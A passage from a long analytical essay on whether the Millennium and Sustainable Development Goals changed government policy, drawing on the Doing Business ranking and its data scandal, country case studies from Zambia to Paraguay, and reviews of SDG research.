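Even if the MDG did shift effort from secondary to primary schools, it may have done some good. Bisbee and colleagues point out that a government without outside pressure may spend money on whatever a narrow elite wants. Where half of children never attend school, secondary schools and universities may serve mostly the better-off, and moving money to primary schools could help far more people. Those children can also go on to secondary school later. Whether the shift was worthwhile depends on who lost a place and what the new pupils learned, which enrolment rates don't measure.

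### The Doing Business ranking

Evidence from outside the UN goals suggests that governments chase measured results when the measure attracts enough attention. The World Bank's Doing Business report, first issued in the early 2000s, estimated the procedures, days and money a firm needed to start up, get a permit or trade across a border. In 2006 the Bank began to rank all the countries it covered. The ranking had no common target or deadline, but presidents and ministers set their own. In 2012, for example, Vladimir Putin ordered his government to raise Russia from 120th place to 20th by 2018.

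*The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) tested whether the rules for starting a business eased faster once the Bank published the full ranking, using the number of procedures, the number of days, the cost and the minimum capital required. All four improved more from 2006 onwards, but they had already been improving. After allowing for a steady trend, only the number of procedures and the cost still showed a shift in 2006, and both shifts were small and only weakly significant. The Bank had been publishing the underlying figures since 2002, which makes a sudden change in 2006 less likely even if governments were responding to the reports.

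Other evidence suggests that governments picked reforms for their effect on the ranking. By 2015 more than 50 countries had committees that used the Doing Business indicators to plan reforms. Countries with a committee gained about 1.03 places for each reform, compared with 0.55 places for the others. They also made more than twice as many reforms. The committees may have been good at finding reforms that scored well. However, Doshi and colleagues didn't know when each committee was founded, so some may have been set up after the country had started to climb. Governments that create such committees may also be more competent in general.

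Leaders had some reason to care about their country's rank. Doshi and colleagues asked 150 American investment professionals how likely they were to recommend investing in an unnamed country, described using Indian economic data. Those told that it ranked 130th rated it about one point lower on a seven-point scale than those told nothing about its rank. A rank of 30th made no clear difference. So a bad rank seems to put investors off, at least in a survey, while a good one may not attract them.

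### Did the measured reforms crowd out others?

*The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, by the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, gives the fullest account of what the Doing Business ranking missed. Rwanda rose to fourth place for access to credit after seven recorded reforms, but in a 2019 survey only 12% of Rwandan firms had bank finance for investment, and firms most often named access to finance as their biggest constraint. Russia climbed from 182nd to 26th place on construction permits, while some constraints that firms reported in surveys got worse. India rose from 133rd to 63rd overall between the 2010 and 2020 reports, but business groups and foreign investors told the evaluators that they hadn't felt the benefits.

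One reason is that the Bank asked lawyers, accountants and other intermediaries about an imaginary standard firm, in only one or two cities per country. When the Independent Evaluation Group compared the results with surveys of real firms, the correlation was just 0.23 for the time needed to get a construction permit and 0.10 for an electricity connection, where 1 is perfect agreement. In one country that had thoroughly streamlined its permits, businesses reported that approval still required a meeting with an official who expected a bribe. The overall score had a higher correlation, 0.77, with managers' views of how burdensome the government's requirements were.

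These cases show that a government can improve its score without helping firms much. They don't show that it neglected other reforms to do so, which would be the substitution effect. The evaluators also found reforms that spread beyond what was measured. Morocco created a committee to work on the Doing Business indicators, and the committee later took on problems that the indicators did not cover. India and Russia extended the reforms to regions outside the ranked cities. In Afghanistan, however, the agenda stayed focused on the indicators. A ranking can evidently get reform started as well as narrow it. Nobody has compared measured and unmeasured regulations across countries as Bisbee and colleagues compared levels of schooling.

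A field experiment in Vietnam is more direct evidence of distortion. Bisbee and colleagues cite Le and Malesky's finding that provincial governments there responded to performance ratings partly by "teaching to the test".

### Changing the numbers

Some people go further and falsify the result. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating. In the case of Doing Business, the World Bank's own staff improperly changed the data for China in the 2018 edition and for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), a report by an outside law firm, examines how this happened. The Bank's board released the report in September 2021 (World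 Bank, *Statement on Release of Investigation into Data Irregularities in Doing Business*, 2021).

The changes for China came while the Bank's management was busy with sensitive negotiations over a capital increase, Taiwan News reported. According to niepelt.ch's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*, staff first tried to lift China from 85th place by other means, such as adding data for Hong Kong. The investigators alleged that when this failed, Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, became directly involved, and three of China's indicators were changed. Georgieva said she disagreed fundamentally with the findings about her role. The investigators found no evidence that the president's office or the board was involved in the changes to the 2020 edition.

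The Bank ended Doing Business that month and, as the Independent Evaluation Group records, proposed a replacement in February 2022. The Bank had been in an awkward position for years, because it depended on the governments it ranked and sold some of them advice on how to improve. The ranking's influence probably made manipulation more tempting, since governments would hardly have cared about the data otherwise.

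Governments were probably less tempted to manipulate MDG figures, because the goals never produced a single official ranking that presidents could campaign on. Education ministries still had some reason to inflate their numbers, since they supply many of the enrolment figures used to judge them, but Bisbee and colleagues didn't test whether any did. They note that vaguer goals would be harder to game but less likely to change what governments do. The SDGs also cover secondary schooling and the quality of teaching, so governments have fewer unmeasured parts of education to neglect. But there are 169 targets, and a government can choose to neglect some of those too.

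## Case studies of how the goals were used

Budgets and enrolment figures can show that something changed after governments adopted the goals, but they rarely show why officials acted as they did. Researchers who study one country closely can ask who proposed a policy, when, and why. Sometimes they can then tell whether a goal changed a decision or was only used to relabel one the government had already made.

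Case studies usually rely on process tracing, in which the researcher lists the possible explanations for a decision, works out what evidence each would leave, and looks for it in documents and interviews. Suppose a ministry hires more midwives in 2009. If the maternal health goal was the reason, memos written before the hiring should mention it, and officials who opposed the hiring should remember losing the argument because of it. If the minister had already promised the midwives in an election campaign, the goal was probably a later justification.

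Officials may credit a goal out of politeness, or because the interviewer brought it up. Green (2015), in *Will the Sustainable Development Goals make a difference on the ground*, suggests leaving the MDGs out of the questions and asking officials which international agreements had put real pressure on them. Case studies are also few, and researchers don't choose the countries at random, so the studies can show that a goal sometimes matters, and how, but not how often.

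### Maternal health in Zambia

Alice Evans's research in Zambia is the most favourable case for the MDGs. It concerns the fifth goal, to cut maternal mortality by three quarters. For *Lessons from the Effective Promotion of Safe Motherhood in Zambia* (2012), Evans interviewed mothers, health workers, managers and donors, watched district health teams at work, and lived for over a month at the motel for members of parliament.

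Adopting the maternal health goal changed little in Zambia at first. Senior managers at the health ministry recalled that before 2006 they discussed maternal health only superficially, because the funding was for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. They paid more attention when they realised that Zambia was off track and falling behind other African countries. One manager found it shameful that a stable country ranked alongside countries at war.

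Officials compared their figures with their neighbours' and disliked the result. This fits the theory of social pressure well, even though the UN did not grade them. In *Amplifying accountability by benchmarking results at district and national levels*, Evans (2018) adds that the comparison inspired officials by showing them what was possible.

The goal most clearly affected decisions about staffing. The ministry and its donors began to judge the ministry's performance partly by the share of births attended by skilled staff. In line with the MDG, they stopped counting births attended by traditional birth attendants, which made the shortage of nurses and midwives obvious. Some donors threatened to delay funding if the indicators were poor. According to one senior manager, the ministry then recruited more staff, expanded a scheme to retain them, spent more on medical training, and within two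 years doubled the number of nurses it trained.

The same manager said that the ministry had chosen the indicator to tackle the staff shortage, so these officials already knew about the problem. The goal helped them by giving them an argument that donors and colleagues found hard to refuse. The effect of embarrassment is difficult to separate from that of the donors' money, since both pushed in the same direction.

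The health ministry's allocation grew by 45% after the 2011 election, but this was probably not another success for the MDG. Evans attributes the increase mainly to the new leadership. The president was a former health minister, his wife was a practising obstetrician, and the party had promised more health spending in its manifesto. Someone at an international donor said the size of the increase surprised them. A researcher with only the budget figures might well have credited the goal, because spending jumped as the MDG deadline approached.

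A bonus scheme for health workers had more mixed origins. In April 2012 the ministry began paying staff in eleven districts partly by results, including results on maternal health. One manager explained that meeting the targets required such extraordinary measures. But officials had designed the scheme in 2006 in response to a global call for proposals, and Britain and Norway paid for it through the World Bank. Several senior managers doubted that bonuses were necessary but supported the scheme for the extra resources.

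Evans also shows that a single interview can mislead. A former director at the ministry, who had helped organise the Zambian launch of the Countdown to 2015 campaign, remembered it as a turning point, but a former finance minister and others whom the campaign was meant to persuade hardly remembered it, if at all.

Evans (2014) points out in *At last, some evidence on the national impact of the MDGs* that the indicator also counts a birth as attended even if the mother has to deliver on the floor, as a Zambian news outlet had recently reported. The Power of Numbers project, in which Fukuda-Parr, Yamin and Greenstein studied the MDG targets one by one, raised similar concerns. By Evans's account, they included governments gaming their indicators at the expense of other spending, and the near absence of human rights from the targets. Evans accepts that some of this is probably inevitable but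 still prefers measurable targets, because Zambian officials took notice of what was measured and compared.

### Women's empowerment in Kenya and Ethiopia

Helena Hede Skagerlind's research on the third MDG, gender equality, is less encouraging. *Development Goals and Gender Equality Change* (Hede Skagerlind, 2020) examined the national plans of 15 countries in sub-Saharan Africa from 2000 to 2015. By 2013, eleven of them had adopted all seven policy aims she associated with the goal, which covered girls' education, women's paid work and women's seats in parliament. Far fewer had attached numbers, dates or budgets to these aims.

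In 2000, Kenya was the only one of the 15 countries with a target of at least 30% women in parliament. By 2015, nine had one. The MDG on gender equality can't explain Kenya's early target, and its influence on the other eight is uncertain. It included women's share of seats as an indicator but set no target for it, so the 30% figure must have come from somewhere else. The goal may still have helped to spread that figure, since governments had to report on the indicator.

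Hede Skagerlind then traced decisions in Kenya and Ethiopia, using documents and 41 interviews with officials, donors, academics and campaigners. She tested four of the ways the goals might have influenced policy: money, social pressure, learning which policies work, and persuasion.

Money and social pressure were the explanations that best fitted the evidence in both countries. In Ethiopia, donors tied debt relief and money from their common fund to the MDGs, and by 2005 the government had made the goals its overall policy agenda. It turned its Women's Affairs Office into a ministry in 2006, but the new gender institutions lacked the resources and authority to do their job. After a 2009 law banned foreign-funded organisations from working on human rights, campaigners inside the country could do little to press for further action.

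Kenya started earlier but followed a similar path. It adopted policies quickly, then left its gender institutions short of staff and money. Donors and non-governmental organisations did most of the work. Implementation improved in the second half of the period under continued pressure, and a new constitution in 2010 strengthened the position of women.

Some individual officials were probably persuaded, but Hede Skagerlind found no evidence that political elites as a group had come to believe in the goal. She points mainly to governments' continued neglect of the institutions they had created. This isn't conclusive, because a government can believe in a policy and lack the money for it. She also acknowledges that the officials who complained of neglect had an interest in making their situation look dire, although other interviewees confirmed what they said. Ethiopia's record makes neglect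 a more plausible explanation than lack of money, because its government reported meeting every MDG except the ones on gender equality and maternal health.

In both countries the goal clearly changed what governments wrote and seems to have had some effect on laws and offices. But if governments act mainly for rewards, they will probably do the easiest thing that earns the reward, which is often publishing a plan.

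### National plans in fifty countries

Elham Seyedsayamdost's survey of the national development strategies that fifty countries had published since 2005 suggests that this pattern extends well beyond Kenya and Ethiopia. Green (2015) reports in *Have the MDGs affected developing country policies and spending* that 32 of the countries had adopted the MDGs as planning tools or adapted them to local conditions, for example by changing the deadline or adding targets.

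Poorer and more aid-dependent countries were more likely to align their plans with the goals. Alignment was especially common among countries that wrote poverty reduction strategy papers, the plans that poor countries prepared to qualify for cheap loans and debt relief. The countries that had not aligned their plans were all middle-income and relied little on aid. This pattern supports the view that many governments adopted the language of the MDGs because donors wanted to see it. But it doesn't prove that aid was the motive, because poor countries also had more reason to care about the goals, since more of their people lacked schools and clinics.

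Seyedsayamdost also checked whether governments raised health spending after publishing their plans. Countries that had aligned their plans with the MDGs were no more likely to raise it than other countries. The health data were poor, and the test would miss shifts within the health budget. Even so, the result weakens the case for treating a mention of the goals in a national plan as a sign of impact.

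### How five governments responded to the MDGs

Sarwar (2015), in *National MDG implementation*, looked behind the plans in five countries, mainly by interviewing staff of the ministries responsible for the MDGs.

| Country | What was already under way | What the government did in the name of the MDGs |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Social safety net programmes from 1998 and 1999 | A presidential instruction in 2010 and a special envoy to push ministries |
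| Liberia | Civil war until 2003, then reconstruction | A steering committee in 2008 and a poverty plan in the language of the MDGs |
| Mexico | Most of its main anti-poverty programmes, in some form, from 2001 | A committee of ministries in 2010 to oversee data and reporting |
| Nigeria | A national poverty strategy | An office to direct and track the spending of money freed by debt relief |
| Turkey | Reforms needed to join the European Union | Progress reports on the results of those reforms |

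Turkey is the clearest case of labelling. In 1987 it had applied to join what became the European Union, and the conditions for membership already covered much of the first six MDGs. Reporting progress on the MDGs let the government advertise these policies abroad. Liberia's committee may have been mostly for show, since neither of the officials Sarwar interviewed mentioned it. When the government drafted its national vision for 2030, it involved nobody from the committee and did not mention the MDGs as possible targets.

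The MDGs helped determine how Nigeria spent its savings from debt relief. Around 2005 its creditors cancelled $18 billion of debt. Because of concerns about how it would use the savings, the government set up an MDG office reporting to the president. From 2006, the federal budget directed the savings to areas such as health, education and water. But the head of Nigeria's statistics office doubted that the money reached the right areas and called the effort "mostly just cosmetic". He thought the areas that improved owed very little to the MDGs.

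In Indonesia, an official in the special envoy's office said that the government raised the health budget as 2015 approached because the country was behind on its health targets. If she was right, the goals changed a spending decision, though she had an obvious reason to think her office's work mattered. The central government also wanted more community health centres and village midwives, but local governments had to fund the facilities, and most newly elected district and provincial leaders preferred to set up their own health assistance schemes.

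Mexico's committee outlasted a change of government, resuming its work two months after a new president took office in December 2012. An earlier effort had faded when a previous government left. The committee's job was to choose data sources, agree on methods and publish results, so its most direct effect was probably on statistics.

Most of the new institutions in the five countries appeared around 2010, about ten years after the Millennium Declaration. Sarwar suggests that governments were first finishing plans they had made before the goals, or that a new UN programme to speed up progress prompted them to act. Zambia's officials also reacted late. If such delays were common, studies that look for a change in the early 2000s will miss some of the MDGs' effects. Friedman, for instance, tested for changes only up to 2008. But late effects had little time to influence results by 2015, so they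 can't explain much of the progress made during the MDG years.

Sarwar has little evidence for each country, and she doesn't claim to show what caused the progress. Still, her finding that governments did best on goals they already had is what one would expect if they implemented the goals selectively.

### The SDGs in Ecuador, the Netherlands and Paraguay

The SDGs gave governments many more goals to choose from, and Ecuador shows how a government can use this freedom. *So three years in, what do we know about the impact* (Green, 2018) summarises what Philipp Horn and Jean Grugel found by interviewing people in and around Ecuador's government. The national government concentrated on the target on inequality between groups and the goal on cities. On inequality, it emphasised disability, an issue on which it had already done impressive work and which mattered personally to the president, who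 uses a wheelchair. It said much less about indigenous people, whose movements it had clashed with.

Horn and Grugel conclude that the national government used the SDGs to legitimise policies it had already chosen. But the city government of Quito, the capital, used the same goals to challenge the national government. It asked why the national government discussed inequality only in terms of disability, and it promoted its own approach to urban development, which was friendlier to private business. There is no sign that this changed national policy, but when a government promises to reduce inequality, others can more easily question which groups it has in mind.

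Abbie Yunita and colleagues found that the Dutch government had adapted some existing arrangements to the SDGs but changed little of substance in its policies, according to Biermann and Hickmann's review, *The Political Impact of the Sustainable Development Goals* (2022). Other rich countries took a similar approach. Sweden called itself a champion of the SDGs at the UN, but its government said the work would take place within existing structures and bring no new resources. Germany's government also said in its revised sustainability strategy of 2021 that it would provide no new resources.

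Dutch, Swedish and German ministers could argue that they already had policies on most of the subjects of the seventeen SDGs. That defence is reasonable where the policies are adequate, but it makes the SDGs more a description of current policy than a reason to change it.

Paraguay adopted its long-term national development plan in 2014, a year before governments adopted the SDGs. Drafts of the goals were already circulating, but the plan can't have been a response to the final agreement. Overlap between the plan and the SDGs is therefore weak evidence that the goals had an effect.

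Siegel and Bastos Lima (2020), in *When international sustainability frameworks encounter domestic politics*, studied farming and food policy in Paraguay, Brazil and Uruguay. Farming is a revealing case because it affects many SDGs at once, and a policy that raises food production or exports may harm forests or small farmers. They describe a tactic of picking favoured goals and presenting them as proof of commitment to the whole agenda. In Brazil, though, the SDGs also gave campaigners and regional or local governments an opening to contest national policy, much as they did in Quito.

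In *Neglected SDGs as gaps in sustainability policy*, Siegel, de Queiroz-Stein and colleagues (2026) examined which goals Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay leave out of their policies on the bioeconomy, the part of the economy based on crops, timber and other biological resources. They attribute the neglect of certain SDGs partly to powerful interests and the way governments make policy. If they are right, better data or more reminders from the UN won't do much to get governments to address those goals.

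Other governments have implemented the goals selectively in different ways. Biermann and Hickmann report that Australia treated the SDGs mainly as a matter for its foreign aid programme, and that China was likely to give more attention to goals that were already political priorities, such as ending poverty. Researchers found that Bangladesh's government had ignored the goals on equality and social justice in its policy on the garment industry, where they conflicted with the interests of the ruling elite. A study in Mexico found that domestic events explained changes in water policy better than the SDGs did.

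### Malmö and Granada

Some cities seem to have done more with the SDGs than national governments have. The Swedish city of Malmö created a sustainability unit to get its departments to work together and to make the 2030 Agenda the main basis for all the city's programmes. The unit also aimed to build the Agenda into the city's budget. This is a more serious commitment than the national government's promise to work within existing structures, although the aim alone doesn't show that the budget changed.

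The results were more tangible in the metropolitan area of Granada, Spain, where a study cited by Biermann and Hickmann examined a monitoring commission that brought residents and organisations together to carry out the SDGs. The commission's work led to a park on the edge of the city and a transport plan. If nobody had planned the park before the commission met, the goals changed a decision, at least by giving people a reason to meet and something to decide, but if the city had already planned it, the SDGs may only have helped it go ahead.

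A city government can often act on the goals more easily than a national one, because it has fewer departments to coordinate and residents can see the results. But Malmö and Granada probably attracted researchers because they were unusually active. Biermann and Hickmann judge that the goals have had rather weak effects on local and regional governments overall. They also note that many studies of cities discuss how the SDGs could be put into practice without showing that anyone has done so.

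## Reviews of the research on the political effects of the Sustainable Development Goals

A handful of well-documented countries and cities can't show how governments in general have responded to the SDGs, so reviews bring many studies together. In the largest, published in 2022 and led by the political scientists Frank Biermann, Thomas Hickmann and Carole-Anne Sénit, 61 scholars covered more than 3,000 studies. They concluded that the goals had changed how people talk about sustainable development but had much less often changed what governments do. This is probably right for the first few years of the SDGs, though the evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests.

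### How the 2022 review worked

The scholars divided into five teams, on global governance, domestic politics, policy coherence, inclusiveness and ecological integrity (the protection of the natural systems that life depends on). The teams searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for work published between 2016 and April 2021. They scanned titles, keywords and abstracts, and dropped studies that barely dealt with the political impact of the SDGs, along with most purely descriptive or theoretical work. Smaller groups then read the hundreds of remaining studies in depth and recorded the effects they found.

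The scholars call this a meta-analysis. In medicine, a meta-analysis usually combines the numerical results of many trials into one estimate. The studies here had too little in common for that, so the conclusions are the teams' judgements about what they had read.

They looked for three types of effect:

| Type of effect | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discursive | How people talk about and justify policy | A minister defends a housing plan as a contribution to SDG 11, the goal on cities |
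| Normative | Laws, regulations or policies, because of the goals | A parliament tightens limits on water pollution in order to meet a target under SDG 6, the goal on water |
| Institutional | Offices, committees, departments or programmes | The Dutch government sets up a body to coordinate its work on the SDGs |

The scholars reserved "transformative impact" for cases where all three types of effect appear throughout a political system. Few policies would meet this standard. A new law that saved thousands of lives would not meet it if the rest of the government did not change, so a finding of "limited transformative impact" doesn't rule out useful smaller effects.

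### What changed and what did not

The SDGs have visibly changed the language that institutions use. International organisations cite the goals in their plans, governments mention them in policy documents, and companies and charities use them in reports and campaigns. By the time of the review, 176 countries had presented a voluntary national review. The promise to leave no one behind spread especially widely among officials and campaigners.

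*The Sustainable Development Goals as a Transformative Force?*, the review's concluding chapter by Biermann, Hickmann and colleagues, reports little evidence that the goals led UN organisations to fundamentally change their mandates, working practices or use of money. Some reforms of the UN's development work were far-reaching, but many had been under discussion long before 2015, and governments gave the agencies conflicting instructions and funded them in ways that made joint work difficult. Each of the 231 SDG indicators has one or more international organisations as its "custodian", and in a modest exception to the overall finding, organisations that share responsibility for an indicator seem to cooperate more.

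National governments mostly linked the SDGs to existing policies, as several of the case studies also found, and rarely moved much money because of them. Many of the new SDG offices kept the government's old priorities or lacked the power to change anything.

The goals were also supposed to make ministries work together. Germany encouraged its ministries to exchange more information, and the Dutch government created its coordinating body for this purpose. The teams found that such steps rarely produced policies that fit together, which they blame on cumbersome bureaucracies, short-term political thinking and fading interest in the SDGs. Some governments put the head of government in charge of the goals, and others chose one or two ministries, but nobody has established which works better.

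Disadvantaged groups gained more recognition in speeches than in legislation. Where governments used the SDGs in this area at all, they mostly did so to justify existing policies, and elites in some countries used the goals to make exclusion look respectable. The reviewers also found no sign that the poorest countries had gained a stronger position in international institutions or the world economy.

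The findings on the environment were the bleakest. The SDGs influenced international discussions of climate and biodiversity, but many of the resulting changes were already being discussed before 2015. In domestic policy, governments in rich and poor countries largely put the social and economic goals first. Biermann and his co-authors think the design of the SDGs partly explains this, because the economic growth that SDG 8 calls for may be incompatible with some of the targets on water, climate, oceans and land.

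One of the review's environmental examples, an electricity plan that South Africa adopted four years after the SDGs, is less convincing. Under the plan, coal would still supply 59% of the country's power in 2030. But coal supplied well over 80% when South Africa adopted the plan, so 59% would be a large fall. The figure doesn't show whether the SDGs contributed to that planned fall.

The more encouraging findings come from outside national governments. Some cities did more than their national governments to build support for the goals, and a few local authorities changed how they raised or spent money. In several countries, campaigners used the promise to leave no one behind to hold public officials to account. Biermann and colleagues note that this use of the promise does not count as evidence of any of their three types of effect. It may still be one of the more useful results of the SDGs,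 especially where campaigners have few other ways to put pressure on ministers.

### The High-level Political Forum as an orchestrator

The reviewers conclude that the Forum has failed to make up for its lack of authority through orchestration, which scholars had hoped it would do. It has not given governments effective guidance on the goals or aligned the work of the UN's many organisations. The reviewers attribute this to a broad and unclear mandate, a lack of resources, and governments that want different things from the Forum.

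The Forum has done better as a place to learn. The national reviews have helped to spread good practice between countries, and non-governmental organisations and cities have gained some new chances to take part. But the reviewers found no robust evidence that this learning led governments to make major changes. They also warn that, because the format is friendly, the Forum may endorse poor performance if campaigners don't act as watchdogs. The 2026 session on Egypt and Rwanda suggests this worry is justified.

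Learning is hard to trace, which may make the Forum look less useful than it is. An official might hear about another country's school meals programme at the Forum in New York, copy it two years later and never mention the Forum. A researcher who interviews the official's colleagues back home would probably miss the connection. Even so, only a great many such cases would amount to orchestration.

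The UN has since tried other ways to orchestrate work on the goals, including the High Impact Initiatives, which it launched at the 2023 SDG Summit to speed up that work through partnerships between governments, companies and other organisations. *Orchestrating multistakeholder partnerships for sustainable development* interprets the initiatives as the culmination of the Secretary-General's efforts to gain more authority over the field. That authority might give the UN a clearer leader, but it would not remove the obstacles inside countries. Hickmann (2025), in *International organizations*, argues that international organisations have limited influence on the SDGs because governments don't treat the goals as their own, prioritise them or fund them.

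### Reasons to doubt the review's conclusion

The review has the same weaknesses as the studies it covers. Many of them relied on the assumption that any step in line with the SDGs after 2015 happened because of the SDGs. The reviewers call this assumption plausible, but it can be badly misleading. If Paraguay had published its development plan in 2016 instead of 2014, such a study could have counted the plan as an effect of the SDGs.

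The teams also kept some studies that had no data but argued convincingly that the SDGs had effects. Both choices would make the goals look more influential than they were, yet the scholars still found few changes in law or spending, which makes the review's pessimism more credible.

The finding that the SDGs changed language more than policy is less secure, because changes in language are much easier to detect. A speech could not have mentioned "SDG 10" before the SDGs existed, so researchers hardly need a counterfactual. A law against discrimination, however, might have passed without the goals, and it counts as a normative effect only if it passed because of them. Even if the SDGs had changed speeches and laws equally often, researchers would have found more changes in speeches. This probably makes the gap look wider than it is, but it can't explain the whole gap, since many studies looked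 directly at policies and found business as usual.

Another reason for caution is that much of the evidence covers only the first three or four years of the SDGs, because papers published in 2020 and 2021 usually describe research from months or years earlier. A review of the MDGs that stopped at the same stage, in 2004, would have missed nearly all the new MDG institutions in Sarwar's five countries, most of which appeared only around 2010. The 2022 review also can't show how the pandemic affected governments' work on the SDGs. Governments may have given the goals less attention, or some may have found a reason to use them in their recovery plans.

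The teams also used Scopus, which covers journals much better than books, and relied mainly on work in English. They acknowledge that data are especially scarce for local government and the least developed countries. This gap matters because, under the MDGs, poorer and more aid-dependent countries most often aligned their plans with the goals. If the SDGs have their largest effects in those countries, the review had little chance of finding them.

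### Little evidence of impact, or evidence of little impact

How much the shortage of evidence counts against the SDGs depends on how many good studies researchers have done. Suppose the goals had shifted spending in every country, and a study of any one country had a 50% chance of detecting the shift. Two independent studies would both miss it a quarter of the time, so finding nothing in both would be weak evidence against a shift. Ten would all miss it only about once in a thousand times, so finding nothing in all ten would be strong evidence.

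By this standard, the review is fairly strong on UN organisations and national governments, which many researchers have studied. It is much weaker on inequality (SDG 10) and on consumption and production (SDG 12), because few scholars have examined the political effects of those goals. For these two goals, we can say only that nobody has shown an effect. The calculation also assumes that the studies are independent and able to detect a change, but many of the studies reviewed had no good way to detect one.

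Meeting the SDG targets would not by itself show that the goals worked. Biermann and his co-authors point out that the world could meet many of the targets even if the goals had no influence. One target is for governments to strengthen their implementation of a World Health Organization treaty on tobacco, which has its own programmes and supporters. Another is for them to "enhance" cooperation on clean energy research, and some progress on that is almost inevitable.

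### Does new language lead to new policy?

Optimists think the change in language may be an early stage of larger political change. In their account, officials first get used to the idea that inequality is their problem, campaigners then use the officials' own words to press them, and budgets eventually change. Critics answer that if major changes were on the way by 2030, new laws and institutions should already have been visible. Some go further and call the SDGs a smokescreen that lets governments and companies appear to act while they carry on as before. These critics argue that the goals do harm, because a hopeful story that everyone can endorse leaves less room to argue about who holds power and wealth.

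The two sides make different predictions. If adopting the language of the SDGs leads to changes in policy, governments that took up the goals early and enthusiastically should later change their laws and spending more than similar governments that did not. If the goals are a smokescreen, those governments should change no more than the others, or even less.

The record of the MDGs gives the optimists only limited support. Seyedsayamdost found no link between plans that followed the MDGs and higher health spending, though Zambia's health ministry did eventually act on the maternal health goal under pressure from donors and unflattering comparisons. Stated commitments seem to lead to policy mainly when someone can insist on it.

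More recent evidence also favours the critics. The research project behind the 2022 review continued until the end of 2024, and its CORDIS summary, *Global Governance through Goals?*, reports a persistent gap between symbolic commitment and real change. The project's researchers mapped the links among 276 international organisations and analysed documents from more than 159. They found that many organisations use the SDGs to justify their existing mandates. One would expect this of organisations that need to please governments, and it held for almost ten years after the goals were adopted. This evidence is not independent of the 2022 review, however, because Biermann, Hickmann and Sénit worked on both.

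### The 2026 special issue

A special issue of the journal *Earth System Governance*, which Hickmann and colleagues introduced in 2026, is somewhat more positive. Its seven studies cover national and local governments, companies, and partnerships between different kinds of organisation. They show that many of these have tried to build the SDGs into their institutions and policies, but the results vary a great deal from place to place. The editors take this as a sign that the goals are starting to become part of political and administrative systems, and that they remain relevant in practice despite the backlash in the United States and Argentina.

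This doesn't contradict the 2022 review, which also found new SDG offices and plans. The seven studies would be stronger evidence of impact if they showed that these arrangements had changed decisions, not just that there had been efforts to integrate a goal. Hickmann and Sénit helped to lead the earlier review, so the more hopeful tone doesn't come from a rival group of researchers with a different standard of evidence.

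The 2022 review mostly examined whether the SDGs had effects. The studies in the special issue examine the conditions under which the goals have effects, which is a better question. Comparing places helps to answer it. If two cities in the same country adopt the same goals and only one changes its budget, researchers can look for what differs between them, such as a committed mayor or a group of residents who keep asking about progress. Researchers would miss such differences if they only looked at an average across all cities.

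### Did soft governance strengthen those already in power?

In a 2025 special section of the journal *Global Policy*, Faude and Taggart argue that the way the world governs the SDGs has itself held back progress. Responsibility is spread across treaty-based organisations such as the UN, informal clubs such as the G20, and more than 5,500 partnerships of governments, companies and charities. *Hybrid institutional complexes in global governance* coined the term "hybrid institutional complex" for such a mixture of public and private, formal and informal bodies.

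In principle, this variety lets more people take part and allows different approaches to different problems, but Faude and Taggart argue that in practice powerful governments and companies pick whichever body suits them. A company that dislikes a proposed regulation can join a voluntary partnership instead and present that as its contribution to the SDGs, with little risk because nothing is binding. Faude and Taggart also report that attempts to orchestrate work on the SDGs have favoured prominent Western-dominated organisations such as the OECD over less visible ones from the Global South.

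Ralston and Taggart (2025), in *The Trojan horse of hybrid governance*, examined how the UN Environment Programme promotes voluntary, industry-led partnerships to reduce plastic waste under SDG 12 while governments negotiate a global plastics treaty. They argue that bringing these partnerships into the treaty talks makes weak rules look respectable and helps the industry avoid stricter ones. If so, the SDGs would have done more harm than good in this area. But the article mostly describes a risk, and concludes only that the arrangement "may reinforce" the status quo. The petrochemical industry also had strong reasons to lobby against a strict treaty even without SDG 12.

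Aid donors have long promised to let recipient countries lead their own development, a principle called ownership. In *Doing Things Right Versus Doing the Right Things?*, Reinsberg compared changes in ownership with changes in SDG progress between 2015 and 2019, using up to 257 pairs of donors and recipients. Countries made more progress where ownership increased. This could be because well-run governments both win more trust from donors and make faster progress, so Reinsberg also used instrumental variables, a method that uses only the part of the change in ownership that comes from an outside factor. The result still suggested that ownership had a causal effect on progress.

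This is useful evidence that donors should respect ownership, but it has limits. Progress on the SDGs is measured by country, so the 257 pairs contain at most 66 separate outcomes, one for each recipient. The method also works only if the outside factor affects progress through ownership alone, and it is hard to be sure of that. The argument against soft governance depends on donors being more likely to keep a binding promise, which the study doesn't test.

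In *Managerialism and the Changing Politics of Inclusion*, Abraham (2025) uses the example of the human rights community to argue that the SDGs have altered what it means to be included in global politics. Inclusion used to mean taking part in decisions, but it increasingly means getting one's demands turned into an indicator, with separate figures for one's own group. A disability organisation might therefore focus on getting statistics on disabled children's schooling. This can work, because officials find it harder to ignore a problem once they have a number for it. But groups whose demands are difficult to measure lose out, and a government can publish the figures without acting on them. If Abraham is right, the SDGs have had a large discursive effect that a search for mentions of the goals would miss.

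In *United Nations 2030 Agenda and the Sustainable Development Goals*, Loginovic and Shields (2025) argue that SDG partnerships help dominant economic groups stay in charge by winning the cooperation of others, while producing little development. Their theory is the broadest in this section and the hardest to test. It accounts for both the broad support for the goals and the poor results, but so does the simpler explanation that governments agreed to the SDGs because agreeing required nothing of them, and then had other priorities.

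Faude and Taggart argue persuasively that voluntary arrangements give powerful actors a lot of discretion. It is less clear that the SDGs made those actors more powerful than they would otherwise have been. Strong states and large companies also influence binding agreements, and they were choosing the institutions that suited them long before 2015.

### Proposals to reform the SDGs

Most reformers agree with Monash Lens' *The SDGs showed us where to go* that the goals provided a direction without the means to get there, but they disagree about what is missing.

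Some would strengthen the Forum. Abraham argues that adding more participants weakens obligations and fragments the work unless the Forum has the resources to coordinate them. More staff and money would also let it follow up on the national reviews, for instance by checking whether a government had done what it promised four years earlier. Governments have already discussed a stronger Forum and more uniform reporting but could not agree on either, presumably because many of them prefer a forum that doesn't embarrass them.

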